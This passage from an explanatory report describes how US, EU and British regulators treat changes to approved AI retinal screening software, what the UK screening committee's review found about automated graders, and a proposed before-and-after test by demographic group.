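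Adapting an approved model can make it a different product in law. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can ask the agency to approve a plan for future changes along with the original device. The plan must describe each type of change and how the manufacturer will test it. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but other significant changes still need one.

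The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to systems that keep learning after they go on sale. It also requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to check their data for bias and, where appropriate, to state how the system performs for particular groups. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. European device law already requires independent approval for changes that could affect a higher-risk device's safety or performance.

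In 2023, Britain's medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), the FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for such change plans. Since June 2025, British rules have required manufacturers to monitor their devices more closely after sale.

Under these rules, a clinic that recalibrates or fine-tunes a system it has bought may take that system outside its approval. The clinic may still be able to make some adjustments without changing the model, since six of the eight systems in the London study came with a second threshold, designed to detect more severe disease.

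A national screening programme can require more of AI software than a regulator does. Scotland has used an automated grader since 2012, and half of the images it graded in 2018 needed no human review, according to *Target Product Profile for a Machine Learning–Automated Retinal Imaging Analysis Software*. But the other British programmes also take images centred on the optic disc, which the Scottish software can't process.

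The UK NSC (2026) did not recommend automated grading for the rest of the country as of May 2026, when it opened a consultation on new evidence. The review behind the consultation found that EyeArt, NEC and EyeCheckup were as sensitive as human graders overall and across age and ethnic groups. They achieved this partly by flagging between 49% and 74% of all visits for human grading. In a system that only sorts images, the extra flags take up staff time but do not send healthy people to hospital.

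The reviewers recommend testing suitable systems in working clinics and reporting the results by screening centre, age, sex and ethnicity. They also call for continued monitoring because companies regularly update their software.

### The missing before-and-after test

No published study appears to have tested a deployed retinal system before and after adaptation and reported the results by demographic group. The handheld-camera trial comes closest, but it did not run the original software on the handheld pictures. The original system's 87.2% sensitivity was measured in different patients with a different camera, so the trial can't show how much the modification helped or which groups it helped most.

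A programme like London's could run the missing test fairly easily. It would process the same images with the old and new versions of the software, then compare sensitivity, specificity and the share of ungradable images in each group. The London data include 4,909 visits by Black patients with referable disease, enough to measure sensitivity in that group to within about 1 percentage point. A company would not need to see patients' diagnoses or ethnicity if researchers kept that information separate and ran the software themselves, as they did in the London study.
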